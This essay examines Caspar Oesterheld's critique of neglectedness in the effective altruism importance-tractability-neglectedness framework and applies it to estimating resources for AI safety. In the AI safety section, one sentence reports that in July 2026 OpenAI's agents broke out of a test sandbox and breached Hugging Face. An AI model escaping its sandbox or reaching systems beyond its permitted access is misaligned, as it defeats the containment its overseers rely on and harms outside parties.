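# Caspar Oesterheld's "Complications in Evaluating Neglectedness" and the case of AI safety

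## What neglectedness means and what Oesterheld set out to show

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and then act on the answer. They put a good deal of effort into choosing between causes, which are problem areas such as malaria or AI safety. They commonly compare causes on importance (how valuable it would be to solve the problem), tractability (how easy it is to make progress on it) and neglectedness (how few resources it receives). This method is usually called the ITN framework, after the initials.

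The reasoning behind neglectedness is that the easy wins should still be available where few people have worked. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argued that this reasoning is hard to apply, because knowing how little a cause receives is not enough to tell how much good more money would do there.

Effective altruists compare causes because they believe that a year of work achieves far more in some than in others. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests that the choice of problem may be the biggest factor in how much good a person does with their career. Donors also have to choose, and Oehlsen (2024) notes in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that many foundations do so based on their founders' prior commitments to an issue, a region or an institution. *Strategic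 cause selection*, by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), warns that donors who follow their passions may not distinguish a project that can save thousands of lives from one with no lasting effect.

A donor can compare two causes directly, such as malaria prevention and schooling, if somebody has measured what a dollar achieves in each and there is some way to convert one benefit into the other. 80,000 Hours recommends doing this where the data exist. For political advocacy, original research and any field whose methods nobody has studied well, the data mostly don't exist, and the ITN framework is a way to compare causes using rougher evidence.

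### From checklist to formula

The *ITN framework* page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, credits the framework to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that later became Open Philanthropy. Early versions were closer to checklists. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, published in December 2013, told readers to look for causes that were important, tractable and "uncrowded". A perpetual motion machine would be enormously valuable, but nobody can build one. CPR is valuable and feasible, but you achieve nothing by taking over from a paramedic who is already giving it.

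Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it under the labels scale, solvability and neglectedness. The quantity of interest is the marginal return of a cause: the good done by the next unit of money or work added to it. That is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

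The middle terms cancel, as Wiebe (2019), in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, points out. "% of problem solved" sits at the bottom of one ratio and the top of the next, and so does "% increase in resources". Strike them out and what remains is good done per extra dollar. The formula therefore makes no claim about the world. It is the marginal return written out at length, and it holds for any cause that already receives some money. (For a cause that receives nothing it breaks down, since a percentage increase on zero has no meaning, an objection raised in *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay by the forum user Arepo.)

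Suppose a cause receives $10 million, solving it completely would do 1,000 units of good, and 1% more money would solve 0.2% of it. Scale is then 10 units of good for each percentage point of the problem solved, and solvability is 0.2 percentage points for each 1% increase in resources. Multiplying the two shows that a 1% increase, or $100,000, does 2 units of good.

If the cause instead receives $100 million and the other figures stay the same, a 1% increase still does 2 units of good but costs $1 million, so $100,000 buys only 0.2 units. With ten times the funding, the same donation does a tenth as much good. This is the whole effect of neglectedness in the formula, and it depends on the other figures staying the same. If 1% more money solved 2% of the better-funded cause instead of 0.2%, an extra $100,000 would do equal good in both cases.

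People who use the framework rarely write out the ratios. 80,000 Hours scores causes on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. The solvability score depends on the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. This definition replaced an older qualitative rating, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains. The neglectedness score depends on annual spending, or on the number of people involved if that gives a lower score. A problem with annual spending of $100,000 or less gets 12 points, and one with $100 billion gets 0.

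Two causes can therefore differ by a factor of a million because of spending alone. In practice the gap is somewhat smaller, because 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. By its figures, the world still spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. 80,000 Hours tells readers to take the summed scores with "a lot of salt" and does not believe that causes differ as much as the scores imply. Even so, its comparisons depend heavily on the inference from a small budget to a high marginal return.

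### Why a small budget should matter at all

Diminishing returns justify that step. This is the pattern in which each added unit of money or work does less good than the one before. The 80,000 Hours piece from 2013 illustrates it with malaria nets. The first nets go to the places where malaria is most common. Later ones go to people at lower risk and prevent fewer cases. Eventually almost everybody has a net and another one is no use. The pattern appears as long as people tend to take the best opportunities first, even if nobody plans this perfectly.

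80,000 Hours thinks that whole problem areas usually have diminishing returns, and it applies this idea to the mass immunisation of children. Immunisation is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there. Wiebe objects that the better-funded of two causes is certain to have the lower marginal return only if both have the same returns curve, meaning the relation between the resources a cause has received and its marginal return. If the curves differ, the better-funded cause may still have the higher marginal return.

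Wiebe is right about the logic, and 80,000 Hours' phrase "less likely" only partly accounts for it. A donor who knows nothing else about two causes has some reason to prefer the one with less money. The strength of that reason depends on how much the curves vary between causes, which Oesterheld had written about two years earlier.

### Three meanings of one word

Oesterheld, a computer scientist with an academic page at Carnegie Mellon University, published the post on his blog, *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*. The post's web address contains the date 25 June 2017, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, also lists it under 2017. The EA Forum's *Neglectedness* topic page incorrectly dates it to 2020.

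Before he gets to any complications, Oesterheld separates three definitions of neglectedness. All three come from 80,000 Hours.

One definition, from 2013, calls a cause uncrowded if adding resources will make more promising interventions happen. 80,000 Hours also called this "room for more resources". Oesterheld finds it quite close to a calculation of expected value (the good each outcome would do, weighted by its probability), so it is clear why it matters. But you need to know a cause well to say whether it has such room. 80,000 Hours reported that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had often looked into causes that seemed uncrowded by simple rules of thumb and found them much less promising.

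On another definition, a cause is neglected if you care about it much more than the rest of society does. This definition comes from 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a research note by Paul Christiano, which argues that if you care about some outcome K times more than society does, spending on it should be about K times as effective by your values, all else equal. Suppose that $1,000 buys either a basket of ordinary goods or ten units of relief from animal suffering, and that society has allocated its money so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good by society's values. Society then values the basket and the ten units equally. Someone who cares ten times as much about animals values one unit as much as the basket, so for them, spending $1,000 on animals does as much good as buying ten baskets.

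The argument assumes that society has spent its money sensibly by its own standards. It also covers only opportunities that society was almost willing to fund, and some of those that society never seriously considered may be arbitrarily bad. Finally, the argument depends on how far your values differ from those of the marginal funder, who is a better comparison than the average person. The marginal funder is the person who cares least about the cause among those who still find it worth paying for.

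The remaining definition is simply the number of people or dollars now going to the problem. The scoring table and the EA Forum's topic page both use it.

Oesterheld treats the caring test and the resource count as proxies for how effective the remaining interventions are. If society has already invested a lot in a cause, the most promising interventions have been taken and less effective ones remain. A small budget or unusual values are not good in themselves. He expects most people to use the two proxies in practice because both, especially the resource count, are easier to measure than the effectiveness of the remaining interventions.

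80,000 Hours' 2013 article supports Oesterheld's account of how the definitions relate. It defines an uncrowded cause by what more resources would achieve. It then tells readers to assess crowdedness by asking whether society undervalues the cause, and adds that it can be useful to look at how many resources are going in relative to the size of the problem. Both are explicitly proxies for what more resources would achieve. In the later scoring table, the count of dollars and staff has become the definition, and the reason for counting them appears separately, under the question of why neglectedness is important.

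Oesterheld also thinks that the proxies fit the words "neglectedness" and "crowdedness" much better than the 2013 definition does. Wiebe agrees about "crowdedness" but not about "neglected", which in everyday English means improperly ignored. In that sense, the advice to work on neglected causes is circular, because one would first have to know that they deserve more attention. The disagreement is partly about English, but anyone who takes "neglected" to mean "wrongly ignored" may treat a small budget as proof that the cause should have a bigger one.

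The three definitions can also give different answers for a single cause. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of global ill health, according to 80,000 Hours, and only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent its physical causes. It is highly neglected by the resource count, but not necessarily by the caring test, at least for a donor who values health about as much as everybody else. It is unclear whether more money would pay for promising work, since one reason for the small budget is that many scientists believe the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours accepts the general point that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others neglect the cause for bad reasons.

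### The claim about translation

Oesterheld's thesis is that anyone who uses the caring test or the resource count has to work out from the result what more resources would achieve, and that this is difficult. A resource count shows how far along its returns curve a cause has moved. Estimating the value of the next dollar also requires knowing the curve itself, and Oesterheld argues that curves differ in scale and shape. In a comment under *Against neglectedness*, he picked out one example from his post, that returns diminish more slowly if the problem is big.

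Oesterheld does not dispute that room for promising work matters. He describes neglectedness as a heuristic for judging how much impact one could have in a cause, and says that people usually combine it with scale and tractability to approximate expected value. He grants that under certain idealised definitions, the product of the three equals expected value exactly. But he says that defining them this way means they are no longer heuristics, and probably does not match how people typically apply them. He therefore criticises the ordinary use of neglectedness, where someone finds that a cause has a small budget and concludes that the next dollar will have a large impact.

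A defender of the framework might answer that the formal version avoids these problems. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a forum post from October 2025, takes roughly that position. It argues that a large portion of the critiques are aimed at the less formal versions, and it defends the formal one. The algebra is sound, but using it still requires estimating solvability at the cause's present level of funding, which takes the same knowledge of the returns curve. In the made-up example, one could hope to find the $10 million figure in published budgets, but not the 0.2%.

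## How the scale and shape of returns change the answer

Ten million dollars covers a much larger share of the work on a small problem than on a large one. Oesterheld's example was that returns diminish more slowly in a big problem, and *Against neglectedness* explains why: a larger problem contains more tasks at each level of difficulty, so it takes more money to get through the easy ones. Building a robust system of global governance takes orders of magnitude more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, so returns to work on governance should fall much more slowly.

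Suppose, as an invented example, that the marginal return of a cause is 1/(1 + R/S), where R is the money already spent and S is the amount at which that return has halved. A small cause has S = $1 million and has received $1 million, so its marginal return is 0.5. A large cause has S = $100 million and has received $10 million, so its marginal return is 0.91. The large cause has received ten times as much money, yet the next dollar does almost twice as much good there.

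Returns on this curve depend on the money spent relative to the size of the problem. A comment under *Against neglectedness* applies the same idea to people: you are harder to replace in a field that is a third full than in one that is half full, even if far more people work in the first.

The scale factor in the ITN formula accounts for this only if the user also adjusts solvability. If we treat the large cause as 100 copies of the small one, its scale is 100 times greater. Its budget is ten times greater, so anyone who gives both causes the same solvability will conclude that extra money does ten times as much good in the large one. The true ratio is 1.8, because 1% more money solves a smaller share of the large cause. Someone who compares only the budgets will instead favor the small cause by a factor of ten, which is also wrong.

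### Problems that pay off only when solved

The curve in that example slopes smoothly downwards, but threshold problems yield little or no benefit until somebody solves them completely. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and gives the examples of developing a vaccine and eliminating an infectious disease. Elections are similar. In the discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, its author points out that if you knew exactly how everybody would vote, winning over another voter would make no difference until you reached the one who gave you a majority.

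*Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant here. If a breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, and every hour contributes equally. That is reasonable if the work will eventually get finished. But suppose a vaccine costs exactly $10 million and other donors will stop at $6 million. A gift of $1 million then achieves nothing, because the vaccine still needs another $3 million.

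Donors rarely know the threshold so precisely. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the forum user finm (2024) contrasts a railway, whose cost people can guess within a factor of two or three, with Fermat's last theorem. When Fermat stated the theorem, a proof might have been six months away, but it took more than three centuries. The value of the next dollar depends heavily on which kind of uncertainty a donor faces.

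Suppose a solution is worth 50 units of good and the problem is still unsolved after R million dollars. If the solution is equally likely to require any amount from $0 to $10 million, the next million is worth 50/(10 − R) units. This value rises with R because each failure narrows the remaining range.

Now suppose the required sum lies between $1 million and $1,000 million and the uncertainty is log-uniform. Each doubling is equally likely to contain that sum, so it is as likely to fall between $1 million and $2 million as between $100 million and $200 million. The value per extra million is then 50/(R ln(1000/R)), which falls steeply at first.

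| Already spent without success | Value per extra million, uniform | Value per extra million, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| $5 million | 10 | 1.9 |
| $9 million | 50 | 1.2 |
| $10 million | already solved | 1.1 |
| $100 million | already solved | 0.2 |

(The log-uniform figures are rates at that point. The whole million after the first is worth about 5 units instead of 7.2, because the rate drops as the money goes in.)

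In both cases, the benefit comes all at once when the problem is solved, and only the donor's beliefs about its difficulty differ. If past spending hasn't solved the problem, it raises the expected value of further spending under the uniform distribution but mostly lowers it under the log-uniform one. So a threshold does not by itself make neglectedness irrelevant, because a donor with little idea how hard the problem is can still expect diminishing returns.

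The log-uniform formula comes from Cotton-Barratt's work on problems of unknown difficulty, which he presented in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, and in a 2014 talk, *Prioritising under uncertainty*. He focuses on one-off problems, such as open research questions, where we don't even know the order of magnitude of the work required. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability. The log-uniform example narrowly fails, with a third in each tenfold range, though he allows for a looser cutoff. The uniform example fails badly, since 90% of its probability lies between $1 million and $10 million.

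Cotton-Barratt offers the log-uniform distribution as an approximation to the middle of a person's real beliefs, and it becomes unreliable near the ends. In the example, returns start rising again after about $368 million only because the calculation treats $1,000 million as a hard upper limit. Real knowledge can also change the shape of returns. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly work for a known sum, the chance of success jumps at that sum. He also tried a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit. The chance of success from one more unit of resources is then α/z, where z is the amount already spent and α sets how thick the tail is, so it always falls as spending rises.

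#### Why a best guess is not enough

finm warns against replacing such a distribution with a single best guess. In the log-uniform example, the median required sum is about $32 million. Suppose other donors will spend $20 million and a group can add another $20 million. If the group treats $32 million as the true cost, it will think that its money makes all the difference and is worth the full 50 units. In fact there is only a 10% chance that the threshold lies between $20 million and $40 million, so the group's money is worth about 5 units.

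Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make work look worse than it is. If others will spend $5 million and the group can add $5 million, the total is well short of the best guess of $32 million, so the group would conclude that its money is useless. But the chance that the threshold lies between $5 million and $10 million is again 10%, because every doubling within the range is equally likely to contain the threshold.

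He also questioned whether extra effort usually decides if a problem gets solved at all, since it often brings forward a solution that would have come later. finm answered that his own model assumes a deadline, but agreed that extra effort is often better seen as speeding up a solution. In that case, the value of extra work can be smooth even when the problem's difficulty is known. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives a related model in which, for the same average odds of success, uncertainty about the true odds lowers the expected effect of extra effort.

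### Where logarithmic returns come from

Returns are logarithmic when every doubling of total resources R does the same amount of good. The marginal return is then proportional to 1/R, so a cause with ten times the money gives a tenth of the return per additional dollar. The neglectedness factor makes exactly this adjustment, so the case for using it with a constant solvability depends largely on how common logarithmic returns are.

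A single problem of unknown difficulty has logarithmic returns only in expectation. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields tend to actually have them. He assumes that a field contains many problems, whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. He also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

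Suppose people solve the easiest problems first. There are about as many problems that cost between $1 million and $10 million as there are between $10 million and $100 million, and the problems in both groups are equally valuable on average. Solving the harder group therefore does about as much good as solving the easier one but costs ten times as much. Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same pattern when people choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost.

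Returns fit the logarithmic pattern less well when people know nothing and work on every problem in parallel. Oesterheld simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of resources, the marginal return fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The drop is smaller than under logarithmic returns because effort becomes more concentrated as fewer problems remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, since a growing field usually finds more questions to work on, but he expects the logarithmic approximation to fail towards the beginning or end of a field.

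Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, assumes logarithmic returns and starts from a baseline problem where doubling resources solves 10% in expectation. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get equally far, and Kwa thinks most problems solvable in theory are easier than that. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, which is rare. Under these assumptions, most problems should fall within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability, while their budgets can differ by far more.

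Kwa says the conclusion depends on the assumption about returns. The cost of having a huge pile of rubbish hauled out of your backyard, for example, is roughly proportional to the amount, so the second truckload does about as much good per dollar as the first. For such problems, Kwa recommends leaving out neglectedness and multiplying importance by the share of the problem that each dollar solves. A commenter objected that only so many trucks fit in a backyard, which is fair but shows only that returns diminish eventually.

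It can also be hard to tell from data whether returns are diminishing. In the discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a commenter cited research on innovation as evidence that they are. The author replied that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but that each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors per year. Returns have therefore fallen if you count doublings but risen if you count transistors. For a charity, the number of lives saved usually matters more than the percentage increase in that number.

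### Set-up costs and economies of scale

When COVID emerged, nobody had spent any money on a vaccine for it. A commenter under Kwa's post points out that increasing spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had an appreciable chance of solving the problem, but increasing it from $1 million to $2 million would not, since $2 million could never pay for distribution to billions of people. The commenter treats logarithmic returns as a starting assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, but in this case the structure was obvious.

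Many new causes have a less extreme version of this problem. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the forum user saulius (2020) describes looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Seemingly nobody was working on either, which he initially saw as an advantage. Then he noticed that before helping any animals, a newcomer would have to build up the knowledge from scratch, start an organisation full of beginners, and persuade people to care about a problem they had never heard of. A donor who wants to support suicide hotlines, by contrast, can fund an existing one.

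Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new cause costs $200,000 to set up and then yields 10 units of good for every additional $100,000. An established cause yields 4 units per $100,000 from the start. A donor with $100,000 gets nothing from the new cause and 4 units from the established one. A donor with $1 million gets 80 units from the new cause and 40 from the established one. But if the larger donor splits the million equally among five such new causes, the money covers only their set-up costs and does no good yet.

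The best choice therefore depends on how much a donor can commit and how much the cause has already received. For this reason, the commenter MichaelStJules proposed defining the neglectedness factor for an investment of a specific size. Another commenter, matthewp, warned that returns may stay almost flat until investment is extraordinarily large, so even a big donor may not get past the set-up stage.

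saulius calls this only a minor argument against new causes, because trying one also shows how promising it is. Some of the groundwork may already exist elsewhere, too. Animal advocates know how to lobby legislators and have an audience that cares about animals, but saulius doubted that their campaigns against large companies would work for baitfish.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, described the pattern as an S-curve on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Returns increase at first, while people work out where they can contribute, and diminish later. His example was war between great powers, where people who accept that the problem is important still don't know what to do about it. He saw this as a reason to concentrate on causes where the groundwork has been done, but he wanted some people to investigate other possible causes.

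Oesterheld made a similar point in a 2017 passage that a reader quoted under saulius's post. He thought that many interventions have increasing returns at first because of learning, specialisation and economies of scale. He wrote that in most causes the first $10,000 probably goes to prioritisation, organising or interventions "that later turn out to be suboptimal".

Economies of scale can continue after the set-up stage. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, whom the same reader quoted, argued that a small charity's fifth employee can easily have more impact than its fourth. A larger team can hire specialists, and some costs, such as legal registration, stay about the same as the team grows. His argument is about single charities, but a cause can have diminishing returns even while some of its charities are still growing to an efficient size.

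The main disagreement is over how long increasing returns last. 80,000 Hours thinks that they might hold at very small scales but that returns usually diminish, most likely logarithmically. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives a reason to be less sure that this is true of charity. In a competitive market, a firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and win customers until its returns stop increasing. A charity can do this only if donors notice that it has become more cost-effective and give it more. Donors to the Against Malaria Foundation might notice, but those who fund an obscure branch of climate research probably won't.

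Feng extends the argument to very large industries. Investment in renewable energy, mostly solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, while solar produced only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that more investment still makes costs fall faster and related industries more effective, so a donor who avoids solar because it is crowded may miss large gains. The example shows that a well-funded industry can still have plenty of room to grow, but not that the next donated dollar does more good than the previous one. Showing that would require an estimate of how much the next dollar lowers costs beyond what governments and investors are already paying for.

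### Fitting any curve into the formula

The October 2025 forum post that defends the formal framework replies that the formula can handle all these shapes. Its author reads the three ratios as derivatives, which are rates of change at a single point:

dG/d$ = (dG/dP) × (dP/dR) × (dR/d$)

Here G is the good done, P the share of the problem solved and R the resources, measured in percentage terms. This is the chain rule from calculus, and it doesn't require diminishing returns, so the curve can rise during set-up and flatten out later.

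The reply is correct, but it leaves neglectedness with a smaller role. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that neglectedness is just one divided by total resources, whatever the shape of the returns curve, so solvability has to capture all the information about that shape. Yet the solvability scores its author found at 80,000 Hours were nearly constant across problems, which makes sense if returns are close to logarithmic everywhere but is hard to justify otherwise.

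A commenter under *Against neglectedness* tested the version that defines solvability by doubling resources. Imagine a village where cash transfers raise each person's wellbeing as follows:

| Total cash received | Total gain in wellbeing |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 9 |
| $3,000 | 12 |
| $4,000 | 14 |
| $5,000 | 15 |

Everyone already receives $2,000, and a donor is considering giving each person another $1,000. Solving the problem completely is worth 15 units per person. Doubling the transfers to $4,000 would add 5 units, or a third of the total, and the donor can pay for half of the increase. The formula therefore gives a gain of 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units per person, while the true gain is 3 units, from 9 to 12.

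The prediction is too low because it averages over the whole doubling. The third thousand adds 3 units and the fourth adds 2, so the average is 2.5, but the donor pays only for the third. For a cause still in its set-up stage, the prediction would be too high, because a doubling might cover the set-up costs while a small gift does not.

Derivatives don't fix this completely. A smooth curve through the table has a slope of 3.5 units per $1,000 at the $2,000 mark, so the derivative version overestimates the gain by half a unit, as much as the doubling version underestimates it. It is exact only for a tiny donation. To get the correct gain of 3, the donor has to measure the effect of the sum they plan to give. The half-unit error is trivial next to the differences of a thousandfold or more that the framework is meant to detect, but the error can be much larger for a threshold problem, where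 the slope just before the solution may be zero.

The derivative version also still divides by zero when a cause has received no money. Another commenter under *Against neglectedness* thought this mattered little in practice, since most people add a small amount to an existing budget. The commenter suggested using absolute amounts for the exceptions. That works mathematically, since the marginal return at zero spending on the curve 1/(1 + R/S) is 1. But saulius found the framework confusing even for causes that have received a little money, and thought it easier to ask directly what he could do and what impact it might have.

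finm recommends a similar approach for threshold problems, partly because multiplying separate estimates can go badly wrong. Imagine a box that contains one of two puzzles, with equal probability. One pays $1,000 but is almost impossible, with less than a 0.1% chance of success in an hour. The other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle you almost certainly can't solve. Instead of scoring the factors separately, finm suggests estimating the value of a solution and the chance that the extra effort makes the difference.

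## Which resources count, with AI safety as the case

A returns curve is useful only once somebody decides how far along it a cause has moved. Oesterheld's post raises several problems with measuring this. Past efforts may have used up the easiest opportunities. Other people may do the work later even if they ignore it now. Causes overlap, so money for one may help another. In moral advocacy, where people try to change what others value, campaigns compete with each other. None of the AI safety examples that follow come from his post.

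AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An annual budget leaves out work done in earlier years, when this field was smaller. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, counted about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and fitted a growth rate of 21% a year. If that rate had always held, the field's total work through 2025 would be about 3,600 person-years. A field that had employed 620 people for 50 years would have accumulated 31,000. The two fields would get the same neglectedness score based on annual resources, but the younger one probably has more easy work left.

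The tasks in AI safety also keep changing. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including the non-profit Redwood Research. Nobody could have done that job five years earlier. Old work can also lose its value. A commenter under a 2020 forum post warned that if AI moves to a different kind of neural network, researchers may have to replace some of their methods for understanding models.

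### Academics who help without trying to

That post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), argues that the usual estimates of the resources going to AI safety were too low, and quotes several of them. In 2016, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that any one of hundreds of companies along a city highway had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety. Seb Farquhar estimated a total of $9.09 million in 2018, and 80,000 Hours gave a figure in 2019 of under $50 million a year for AI safety or work on the worst biological risks.

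These counts mostly covered people who were deliberately working on the long-term problem. The post adds academics whose work happens to help. It starts from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplies this by the share of their work that is relevant:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that goes to capabilities (what AI systems can do), and S is the share that goes to short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. Robustness research is an example, because a system that noise easily breaks is both unsafe and less useful. SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI.

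Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 90,000 academics, C is 90%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are each 10%. SR is then 0.009 + 0.005 = 1.4%, or 1,260 people. Under the post's assumption that a unit of this work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed at the problem, these academics are equivalent to 252 dedicated researchers. By comparison, a roundup of the dedicated field's research in 2019 listed about 110 AI researchers.

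SL appears in both terms, so the whole estimate depends on it. If SL is 2% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 252 researchers to 50, and if short-term work doesn't help with the long-term problem, it falls to zero. The post's own estimates range very widely, and its author is highly confident only that the academic contribution is notable. The author concludes that AI safety is less neglected than people thought but probably keeps its priority, because the field is still tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities and small relative to its importance.

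Several commenters thought the discount should be larger. One of them, Buck, argued that AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) probably needs really focused attention, and that people working on something else won't help much with the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the invented example, with 110 dedicated researchers, that would require a discount of about 96%. He also pointed out that the post listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and he named two from the dedicated field in a single year that seemed more important. Another commenter, Vojta, wouldn't have been surprised by a discount anywhere from 10% to 98%, or from 1,134 researchers to 25 in the example.

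The nine contributions were only the ones the author happened to know of, so the comparison doesn't settle much. But Buck's approach of comparing results is better than guessing at SL, and the author agreed that weighting by value would be better than a headcount.

Another reply was that nearly every cause gets indirect help. One commenter wrote that it would be odd to deny that animal welfare is neglected just because a huge academic field studies animals. If every cause gets the same proportion of indirect help, counting it doesn't change their ranking. The author accepted this but thought the absolute level still mattered to people planning work in AI safety, who need to know whether thousands of academics are about to join them.

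Indirect work also affects tractability. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort under neglectedness and adjusts for the rest under solvability. Suppose returns are logarithmic, a cause receives $10 million of direct work, and other fields contribute as much as another $40 million would. An extra $1 million then raises the total effort by 2%. Someone who counts only direct work will see a 10% increase, so they have to make solvability five times lower, or the cause will look five times better than it is.

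### Where the cause ends

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes counting the resources that go to a particular solution instead of those that go to a problem. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war, for example, but only a small fraction of that amount goes to ways of feeding people during a nuclear winter. A commenter replied that causes are clusters of solutions, grouped in whatever way helps planning. You can aim for a broad cause over 10 or 20 years, but the best solution within it will probably change in that time.

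The boundary makes a large difference in AI safety. In McAleese's list, active organisations classed under interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, have 122 full-time equivalents, while those classed under agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems, have 8. The figures are rough, and each organisation gets only one category, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count towards interpretability. Still, a donor who draws the boundary around agent foundations will find it almost 80 times more neglected than technical AI safety as a whole.

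You can make almost anything look neglected by defining its category narrowly enough. One of the commenters on solutions, who works in biotech, gave the example of a startup that makes sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. Almost no other companies make those sensors, but many sell competing tests. A small count is more informative if the field can't succeed without that kind of work. As a commenter on the academic model noted, it's fine to neglect one of two interchangeable methods, but not if both are necessary.

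### How large the field is now

McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. A technical safety researcher in academia objected that the estimate counts the staff of AI safety organisations, while many people do such work elsewhere, and McAleese agreed. The estimate also overcounts somewhat. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was specifically relevant.

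The most detailed source on money is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November. The grants in its table total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

| What the count includes | Size |
|---|---|
| Technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | 90 people |
| Staff of all active technical safety organisations, 2025 | 620 people |
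| The same plus policy, governance and advocacy, 2025 | about 1,100 people |
| Grants by the funders in Manifund's table, 2025 | about $570 million |
| Expected grants in 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | about $1.6 billion |
| Expected grants in 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation | about $1.85 billion |

Olson (2026) remarks in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That is consistent with the first row, but the whole field would need several such flights.

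The 2026 totals are less reliable than the 2025 one. More than half of the money is a $1 billion allocation by Coefficient Giving for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation's programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient funds organisations that make grants themselves, though Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. But the table leaves out what AI companies and most governments spend on safety, as well as Nvidia's promise of computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain.

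Even so, the figure has grown 37-fold since 2019, from $50 million to $1.85 billion, which lowers a cause's score on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale by about three points.

A headcount also doesn't measure what people have to work with. Two teams of ten can do very different amounts of research if one can afford far more computing power, especially if AI systems do part of the work. A budget reflects this difference better, provided it includes the cost of computing.

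### Money that may come later

Future donations could raise AI safety funding well above the 2026 total. TNW reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion for all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety (an invented share), the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund's total for 2026.

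*Neglectedness is not enough* gives a more general reason to expect growth. It argues that neglect caused by unclear thinking is less stable than neglect caused by a lack of empathy, because people have an incentive to correct their unclear thinking. Its examples of the first kind are climate change and AI, which have received more resources as the threats became harder to ignore.

How this affects a donation today depends on the project. If later donors would pay for the same work, giving now mostly makes it happen sooner, which may still be worth a lot if dangerous systems could arrive before the later donations. Training people to lead research teams may become more valuable, since a large increase in funding will create more need for them. 80,000 Hours has no general method for counting future effort, and it's hard to see how there could be one.

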